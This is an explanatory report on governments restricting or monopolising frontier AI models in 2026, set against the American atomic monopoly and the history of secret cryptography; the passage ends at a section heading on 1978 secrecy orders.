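# Government monopolisation or withholding of advanced AI: risks, precedents and proposed safeguards

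## What it means for a government to withhold AI

A government withholds artificial intelligence when it keeps an AI system, or the system's full abilities, from people who would otherwise have had it. It can build a system in secret, take control of the company that makes it, forbid its release or decide who may use it. Taken far enough, these acts create a government monopoly, in which only a government, or those it picks, can build or use the most capable systems. States have tried to keep other technologies to themselves, most famously the atomic bomb. Withholding AI was largely hypothetical until 2026, when the United States began to restrict frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead in making them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from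 the think tank Center for American Progress, also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers.

### How people get to use a frontier model

Developers train a model by running vast quantities of data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the output is good. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Control over a model therefore depends largely on where the weights are stored and who can copy them.

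At first, only the developer's own staff use a new model. They test it and may use it for the company's programming and research before anyone outside knows it exists. Sometimes outsiders join the testing. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use, in June 2026. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped its own teams attack the model's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total.

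Most people use frontier models through hosted access, which means the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. They do so through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call on another. Because the developer keeps control of the model, it can block certain requests, watch for suspicious accounts, drop a customer or switch the model off for everybody, as Anthropic did within hours of a US order on 12 June 2026.

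Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that this gives businesses control over their data and running costs, though not necessarily access to the training data or an unlimited right to modify and redistribute the model. Chinese companies are important suppliers of open-weight models.

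A government can step in at each of these stages, and what it can achieve depends on which one it chooses. While a model is still in internal use, officials can take over the work, demand to see the model, or forbid its release. Once the developer offers hosted access, they can order it to cut off some or all of its customers. With open weights, they have to act before publication; afterwards they can punish people who share or use the file, but the copies remain. The two leading AI powers have targeted different stages. The American order of June 2026 ended foreigners' hosted access to models whose weights they had never held. China published draft rules in October 2026 that would do nearly the reverse. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes limits on sending weights and source code abroad for models above certain thresholds, including a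 size of two trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover API access.

### Classification and export control

States that try to hold technology back often use classification, a formal government decision that information is secret, with penalties for disclosing it. In a small example, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models perform at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share an assessment with the model's developer, but the public cannot see the threshold a model must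 meet to be covered.

Export control laws require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. Governments use them mainly for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. These laws do not formally restrict access for a country's own citizens, but they can do so in practice. The June 2026 order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

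### Five forms of withholding

The forms of withholding, from strongest to weakest, are a secret state project, the takeover of a developer, a ban on release, selective access with government approval, and government access before release.

In a secret state project, a government or its contractors train a model as classified work, and the public may not know that it exists. The United States built its first atomic bombs this way during the Second World War. There is no public evidence that any state has trained a frontier model in secret, though secrecy would hide one. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, with a mission to use "sovereign Super Intelligence". The name is poor evidence of a new state effort, because the department said existing programmes and partnerships would continue under it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames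 CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

In a takeover of a developer, the state gains control of a company that already builds frontier models. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the free-market R Street Institute, separates "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take such stakes, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). The nearest thing to a forced takeover came earlier that year, on 24 February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow the military unfettered use of its model. Axios reported in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) that Hegseth threatened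 either to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, and make it tailor the model to military needs. This was a demand for supply more than an attempt to withhold AI, because even if Hegseth had carried out the second threat, Anthropic would have kept its owners and could have gone on serving other customers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that the United States has not pursued total nationalisation but is already moving towards a softer form. The 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization* predicted that officials would add controls one by one until regulation and nationalisation became difficult to tell apart.

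A ban on release stops a developer from offering a model or forces it to withdraw one. The June order in effect forced the withdrawal of two models already on sale, Fable 5 and its cyber-capable sibling Mythos 5. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restriction on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. Officials based the order on export rules. No American statute directly addressed blocking an unsafe model, and members of Congress proposed several bills during 2026 to create such a power. In late October, CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported that the senators' version had not moved forward.

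Under selective access, a developer may release its model only to users whom officials have approved. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 to around 20 companies. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. Axios also reported that on 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

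Early government access, in which officials see a model before other outsiders do, is the mildest form of withholding. Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". That limit covers only the period before the partners get access, so ordinary users may wait longer than 30 days. Whether early access counts as withholding depends on the delay. Government testing that runs alongside a developer's own preparations, as with Fable 5, need not keep the model from anyone. But it does give officials the knowledge and opportunity to ask for further limits. After OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before launch, the government asked it to limit the release.

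### When a company holds back its own model

Developers also withhold models voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because of its cyberattack abilities. Instead, it let a group of partners use the model for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls this a first, but there was at least a forerunner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that OpenAI released its much weaker GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to assess it. Would-be users are shut out whether a developer or a government withholds a model, but the two cases differ in who made the decision and who can reverse it.

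One way to tell whether the government or the company withheld a model is to ask whether the company would have released it if the government had done nothing. By Anthropic's account, it would not have released Mythos Preview. OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". By this test the government withheld GPT-5.6, although it issued no order and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary.

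It is harder to establish how free OpenAI was to refuse. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites unnamed sources who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. Altman almost certainly knew that Lutnick's department had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier. But a source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation. Companies also have commercial reasons to comply. RUSI points out that being named a trusted partner may be valuable to a developer.

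Officially, the administration's requests to AI companies are voluntary. Trump's order says it does not create a mandatory licence for new models, and a White House official told CNBC, for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Critics doubt this. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The libertarian Cato Institute, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, suggests the word "jawboning", which means threatening a company with sanctions to get it to agree. It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, who has said that the administration will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". If he means it, a company that refuses a request may then face an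 order.

### Reasons for withholding, and fears about it

Fear of misuse motivated most of the restrictions of 2026. A capable model that helps security engineers find and repair software flaws can also help criminals and hostile states find and exploit them. There is similar concern about help with biological and chemical weapons. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) does not currently appear possible. A government that trusts the safeguards less than the developer does may want fewer people to have access to the model.

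Another worry is that rivals will steal a model. Anyone who copies its weights gets the model without paying for its training, and can use it where the developer can't monitor or stop them. Limiting the number of people who handle the weights gives spies fewer chances to steal them. Trump's order lists protection against "exploitation and theft by adversaries" among its aims.

Officials may also want time to repair security weaknesses. If banks, hospitals and utilities can use a new model a few weeks before everyone else, they can fix flaws in their systems before attackers get it. Trump's order set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to find flaws and distribute patches.

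Military advantage is the oldest motive for withholding. Cameron Stanley, who leads AI work across the Pentagon, said in November 2026 that his office's mission was to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". A military can buy good systems without keeping them from civilians, but its lead lasts only as long as its rivals lack something equivalent, so it has a reason to want abilities that nobody else can buy.

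People who worry about governments withholding AI tend to cite concentrated power first. An official who decides who may use a model can reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and excludes the Democratic National Committee.

A second fear is that withholding AI could weaken cyber defence by shutting out people who protect computer systems for a living. OpenAI made this complaint in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* about the restriction it had accepted. Rozenshtein adds that controls on foreign nationals could lock out some of the developer's own researchers, including some needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

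Withholding AI also means losing benefits in products, research and trade. Thierer argues that political direction would replace the competition through which companies discover what works. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, warns that every unpredictable pause in American access pushes developers and governments abroad towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good.

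Finally, critics fear that nobody outside government will be able to check what officials do. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the administration had no plans to publish the rules for vetting new models, and they were still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law. An American company that disputes a decision, or a citizen who suspects favouritism, has no published standard to check the decision against.

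## The American atomic monopoly and its end, 1939 to 1958

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. In those years Congress made wartime secrecy permanent and put a whole industry under state ownership, while American diplomats offered to hand the technology to an international body. Writers on AI often look to this history for lessons, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of their works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

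### How atomic secrecy began

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled Nazi Germany, realised that a splitting atom might release neutrons, which could split more atoms, and that this chain reaction might power a bomb. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission so that German scientists could not learn from them. A French team published anyway, and American physicists began to hold papers back in earnest only in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, recalled that physicists had started the secrecy, not generals or security officers, and that Szilard was the man most responsible. He is quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI.

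Probably the most important result they withheld concerned graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and American measurements showed that graphite would work. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher cite Arvin Quist, a historian of classification, who thought the German project might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American figures. But withholding the figures mattered so much only because the Germans had made a mistake, which the Americans could not have counted on. In a study of Szilard that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best.

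The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme that Britain joined as junior partner, replaced this self-restraint with military rules. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes a strict policy of compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what their own task required. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, most without knowing what they were making. Congress paid about two billion dollars for it, although only a handful of members knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. In Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a set of reviews of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, the historian Michael Falcone stresses that the American state had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and improvised one.

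On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published an official account of the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it from the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission, the organisation of the work and, in general terms, how the project made plutonium and separated uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Smyth left out the design of the bomb and most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Groves wanted to satisfy a public that had just learned of the weapon, and to give thousands of scientists and workers a clear rule that they could talk only about what was in the report.

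Wellerstein argues that this choice protected the secrets that mattered. Readers focused on basic physics and high-level decisions, and few asked about the engineering. But a rival could also learn from the report which methods had worked and were therefore worth trying. The designers of the first Soviet bomb read it, and a Russian edition appeared in 1946, as Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues note.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

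On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*, which transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. If a military liaison committee objected to something the Commission did, the secretary of war or the navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

Only the Commission could own plants that produced fissionable material (plutonium or enriched uranium), except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also took ownership of all such material in the country, and the government compensated the previous owners. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or export the ore once it had left the ground.

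In principle, the Act allowed private companies to use atomic energy under licence. Before the Commission could license any kind of industrial use, it had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. But it could not license an activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product. Ordinary power reactors make plutonium, so this clause alone kept private companies out of nuclear power.

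Congress also created a new category of information, "restricted data". It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power. Information in these fields was secret from the start, without an official having to classify it, unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish. This applied even if it was produced outside the government, and lawyers later called such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face execution if the jury recommended it. Disclosing it with only "reason to believe" that it would help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress was continuing the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" in peacetime.

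Patents did not fit this system because they reward inventors for publishing. Congress barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, revoked existing ones with compensation, and required inventors to report such inventions to the Commission, generally within sixty days.

The Act also cut off Britain, America's closest ally. It barred exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its rules on restricted data prevented the sharing of weapons information. Britain had begun its own bomb programme before the United States did, and had moved its experts into the American one during the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after victory, but the agreement was secret and most members of Congress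 did not know of it when they voted. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later told Churchill that he would not have proposed it if he had known. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952.

### The offer of international control

While Congress debated the Act, the State Department was working on a plan to give up the monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to study international control. David Lilienthal, a public administrator, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the premise that no country could keep the bomb to itself. The basic science was known worldwide, the industry required was one that every country wanted to raise its standard of living,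 and the incentive for others to catch up was "overwhelming".

The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national atomic programmes whose governments had merely promised not to build bombs. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should carry out the dangerous activities itself: controlling uranium and thorium supplies, producing fissionable material and researching explosives. Nations and private bodies would keep as much freedom as possible in everything else. Inspectors could spot cheating more easily under this system because any uranium plant outside the Authority would be a violation, even if its purpose was peaceful.

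The Americans would disclose what they knew in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage might save up to a year for a rival otherwise capable of building a bomb in five, and it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast. The committee thought American secrecy did little to slow most of the work such a rival would have to do. Secrecy also hindered the public debate that the report was meant to start, because the consultants could not publish all the facts they had relied on.

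Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority and its ownership of dangerous activities, but he added punishments. His speech, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed as offences illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Penalties were to be swift and certain, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He reasoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Los Alamos National Laboratory contrasts this with the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate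 punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), summarised Gromyko's proposal as a ban on making and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. The two sides disagreed mainly about the order of events. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the control system was working. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to surveys and inspection and give up the prospect of its own bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would give up their weapons first and trust that a workable control system would follow.

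In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that better drafting would not have saved the talks. They call the failure "overdetermined" because the two powers had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other increasingly since early 1945. They also found that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. He had sped up his own bomb project after Hiroshima. Neither government had been ready to depend on the other, and the dispute over the veto gave both a respectable reason to stop negotiating.

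### Why the monopoly ended in 1949

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from it a few days later, and Truman announced the test to the public on 23 September.

American officials had disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. In 1944 the government's chief scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves spoke of as long as twenty. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. It repeated those dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. Bush and Conant had reasoned from what any industrial country could do with published physics.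 The intelligence analysts had little evidence about a closed country, and Groves relied too heavily on uranium being scarce.

Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the young American physicist Theodore Hall independently gave it further information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American design.

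The Soviet Union still had much to do once it had the design. Rindzevičiūtė quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who points out that Soviet solder, washers and epoxies differed from American ones, so engineers had to work out the properties of their own materials even where they had full American details. Uranium was a larger problem, because Groves had tried to buy up the world's known supplies of good ore, and the Soviet project was short of it until miners found enough in Central Asia and Soviet-occupied eastern Europe. The Soviet Union then had to build reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium. These jobs took up most of the four years, and espionage could not replace them.

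### Private industry and Britain return, 1951 to 1958

Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, keeping so much secret from American companies and allies was hard to justify. Congress first loosened the rules in *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the Atomic Energy Commission share some restricted data with other nations if the president approved and a congressional committee had been told.

President Dwight Eisenhower went further in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He acknowledged that the American monopoly had ended years before and that other countries would eventually learn how to make atomic weapons. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with much less power than Baruch had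 wanted for his Authority. It did not own the world's dangerous plants, and its main task became checking that civilian material was not diverted to military use.

*Public Law 703*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, changed domestic law to let companies build and own reactors under licence, and provided for hearings and judicial review of licensing decisions. The government continued to own the fuel until 1964. The Act also kept the category of restricted data. The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* show that the ban on sharing this data with other nations remained in force, except where a separate section allowed cooperation.

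In 1958 Congress amended the Act to allow exchanges of weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" of their own, a condition that only Britain met. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had alarmed American leaders and made them want stronger allies. Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Twelve years of withholding had not stopped Britain from building the bomb, but had led it to spend scarce money and talent repeating work that its own scientists had helped to do in America.

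### What secrecy achieved and what it cost

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1940s. Mark and Scher note that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing one, and they suggest that restricted data may deserve some indirect credit. It is hard to say how much. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design. This suggests that design secrecy may delay well-trained people by a few years, and others by longer. Uranium and plutonium are much harder to obtain than a design, and export controls, treaties and alliances have also discouraged states from seeking weapons. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* concludes that secrecy has had limited value in preventing the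 spread of weapons.

American civilian nuclear power came later than it might have. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957, more than a year after Britain had connected Calder Hall to its grid. The ban on private reactors only partly explains the delay. Coal was also cheap, reactors were unproven, and the weapons programme had priority for uranium and engineers.

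Secrecy also protected officials from embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and then for the Commission injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium, almost always without telling them what it was. In April 1947 a Commission official instructed staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that might turn public opinion against them or lead to lawsuits. Most Americans learned of the experiments only in the 1990s, when a journalist identified some of the patients and a presidential committee opened the files. Sudha Setty, a law professor who contributed to the roundtable on Wellerstein's book, argues that officials used nuclear secrecy more generally to hide failures with high human and environmental costs.

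After 1954 the Commission also had two conflicting duties, to promote nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. During the 1960s critics accused it of setting weak rules on radiation and reactor safety. Outsiders had difficulty checking this because the Commission controlled much of the information and employed many of the experts. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian plants to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

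### *United States v. Progressive*

The government asked a court to enforce "born secret" against the press only once. In 1979 The Progressive magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland, an activist with no security clearance, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy claimed that the article still contained restricted data, because the law covered information regardless of its origin.

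American courts are very reluctant to impose prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance. But Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction against The Progressive in March 1979. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would do serious but reversible harm, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help bring about nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and The Progressive published the article.

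No higher court has therefore decided whether the government can classify what private citizens work out for themselves. Suing also had a practical weakness, because it showed the public that the government thought Morland's account worth suppressing, which nobody could have known for certain before. Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect courts to presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Warren accepted that argument about the hydrogen bomb, but it would be harder to make about an AI paper whose dangers experts dispute.

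### Nuclear technology and AI compared

Nuclear technology and advanced AI share some of the features that led Barnard and colleagues to doubt that the American monopoly would last. Both are dual-use, their basic science is widely known, and rival states have strong reasons to catch up. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, takes Soviet spying as a warning. He expects that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak key ideas and that its rivals would stay close behind.

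The comparison is much weaker for copying. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) observes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after Fuchs handed over the bomb design, but a spy who copies a model's weights has something close to the finished product.

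Training a new frontier model resembles making fissionable material because it takes vast numbers of advanced chips that few companies can manufacture. Some researchers therefore propose to control chips as governments control uranium, and this idea underlies several plans for international control of AI. Hatz reports that its supporters concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that hardware controls may achieve little once a trained model's weights are public. Chip controls could slow a rival trying to train its own model but would do less to stop one that has stolen an existing model.

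In 1946 the American government already owned the plants, the material and most of the know-how, and there was no nuclear industry or customers to object. Private companies, by contrast, develop most advanced AI, and people around the world already use it at work. A "Manhattan Project" for AI would therefore require a government to take over or overtake an existing industry, which Truman never had to do. Zaidi and Dafoe add that everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory. That makes it harder for officials to win public consent for controls as severe as those of 1946, and for the public to judge whether officials who ask for them are right.

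## Secret cryptography and its release to the public, 1951 to 2000

Cryptography is the practice of scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until the 1970s governments did nearly all the serious work on it, both to protect their own messages and to read other people's. The National Security Agency (NSA) does both jobs in the United States, as does Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. Both agencies had a reason to keep good ciphers from the public, because anyone who used one would be harder to spy on. But a cipher is much harder to withhold than an atomic bomb, because it needs no uranium or reactors, and anyone who understands the mathematics can publish it or turn it into a program for others to copy.

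### The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

Patents gave American officials one way to control what inventors published. A patent applicant has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to make it, and the government normally publishes the description. During both world wars it kept some applications secret. By 1951 the United States was about to make peace with Japan, which would have automatically opened the wartime files (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). Congress therefore passed the Invention Secrecy Act, which allowed secrecy orders in peacetime too.

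The Patent Office screens each application against a list of sensitive subjects and lets the defence agencies inspect any that match. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, said that the Patent Office "waits table" for the agencies. The list is itself secret, but Nestor describes a 1971 version that included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

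An inventor under a secrecy order gets no patent and may not describe the invention to anyone who did not already know about it. The US Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets penalties of a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison and the loss of any claim to the invention. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce, though often without knowing why the agency objected.

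Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by declaring that the national interest still requires it. Orders continued automatically during a national emergency, and the emergency Truman declared in 1950 kept them in force without review until March 1979. The House committee found an order on radar-absorbing tiles that lasted until 1975, more than four years after the Air Force had declassified the tiles.

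Inventors can claim compensation once the Patent Office has decided that they would otherwise have received a patent. The agency may agree a full settlement. Failing that, it can pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The committee heard of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the department's patent board had requested. The department had rejected ten and settled eight. Its agencies argued that an invention that only the government could buy had lost no value if the government did not want it. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", and added that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

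Official figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, after a year in which the government imposed 356 and lifted 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* gives the same total and reports 102 new orders and 30 lifted, which accounts exactly for the rise from 2024. Most orders cover inventions that the government paid for. New orders on private inventors averaged 15 a year between 2020 and 2024, and the NSA requested only two of the 674 new orders of all kinds in those years.

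The Act has an obvious gap because it covers only people who apply for patents. A researcher who wants to publish, or an AI company that keeps its methods as trade secrets, doesn't have to submit anything to the Patent Office. Nestor adds that changes to patent law in 2013 gave inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before filing, so a secrecy order may come too late to keep much of it secret.

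### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

Traditional ciphers require the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance. Armies could send keys by courier, but this was hardly practical for strangers who wanted to do business. If 1,000 people want to write to one another privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair.

James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, began to doubt in 1969 that secure communication required a shared secret key. He had read a wartime paper from Bell Labs about a telephone on which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it from what came through. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, yet the speaker needed no key. In a secret report of 1970, Ellis argued that mathematics should allow something similar for written messages. He could not find a suitable method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973.

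Cocks relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, whereas working out the primes from the product is extremely hard. With very small primes, his method (in the slightly more general form that later became public) works like this:

1. The receiver chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She publishes 33 and another number, 3. This pair is her public key, and anyone can use it to write to her.
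3. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 20. She then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 3 and divides by 20. The answer is 7, and she keeps it secret.
4. Someone who wants to send her the message "4" calculates 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
5. She raises 31 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

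An eavesdropper who sees 33, 3 and 31 can read the message only by finding the secret 7, and the obvious way to find it is to split 33 into its primes. This is easy for 33, but nobody knows how to do it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer for the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. They agree openly on a large prime and a smaller starting number. Each picks a secret number, raises the starting number to that power, divides by the prime and sends the remainder to the other. Each then raises the remainder they received to their own secret power and divides by the prime again. Both get the same remainder, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper can see the remainders they sent but has no quick way to recover either secret number.

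Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published Williamson's method in 1976 without knowing of his work. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered a version of Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ was therefore between two and seven years ahead of the public, depending on whether one counts from a working method or from Ellis's idea.

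GCHQ seems to have done very little with that lead. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and in 1976 Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove it secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the British inventors also missed the most valuable uses. They did not see that their discovery would solve the problem of distributing keys to businesses and the public, and they did not think of digital signatures, which are made with a private key and can be checked by anyone with the public key. Diffie and Hellman thought of both, and the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits their ideas as the foundation of most of the security methods regularly used on the internet.

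GCHQ disclosed its discovery only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that GCHQ released the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The secrecy had not kept public-key cryptography from the world for long, but it had prevented outsiders, who had more varied problems to solve, from working on the British version.

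### The secrecy orders of 1978

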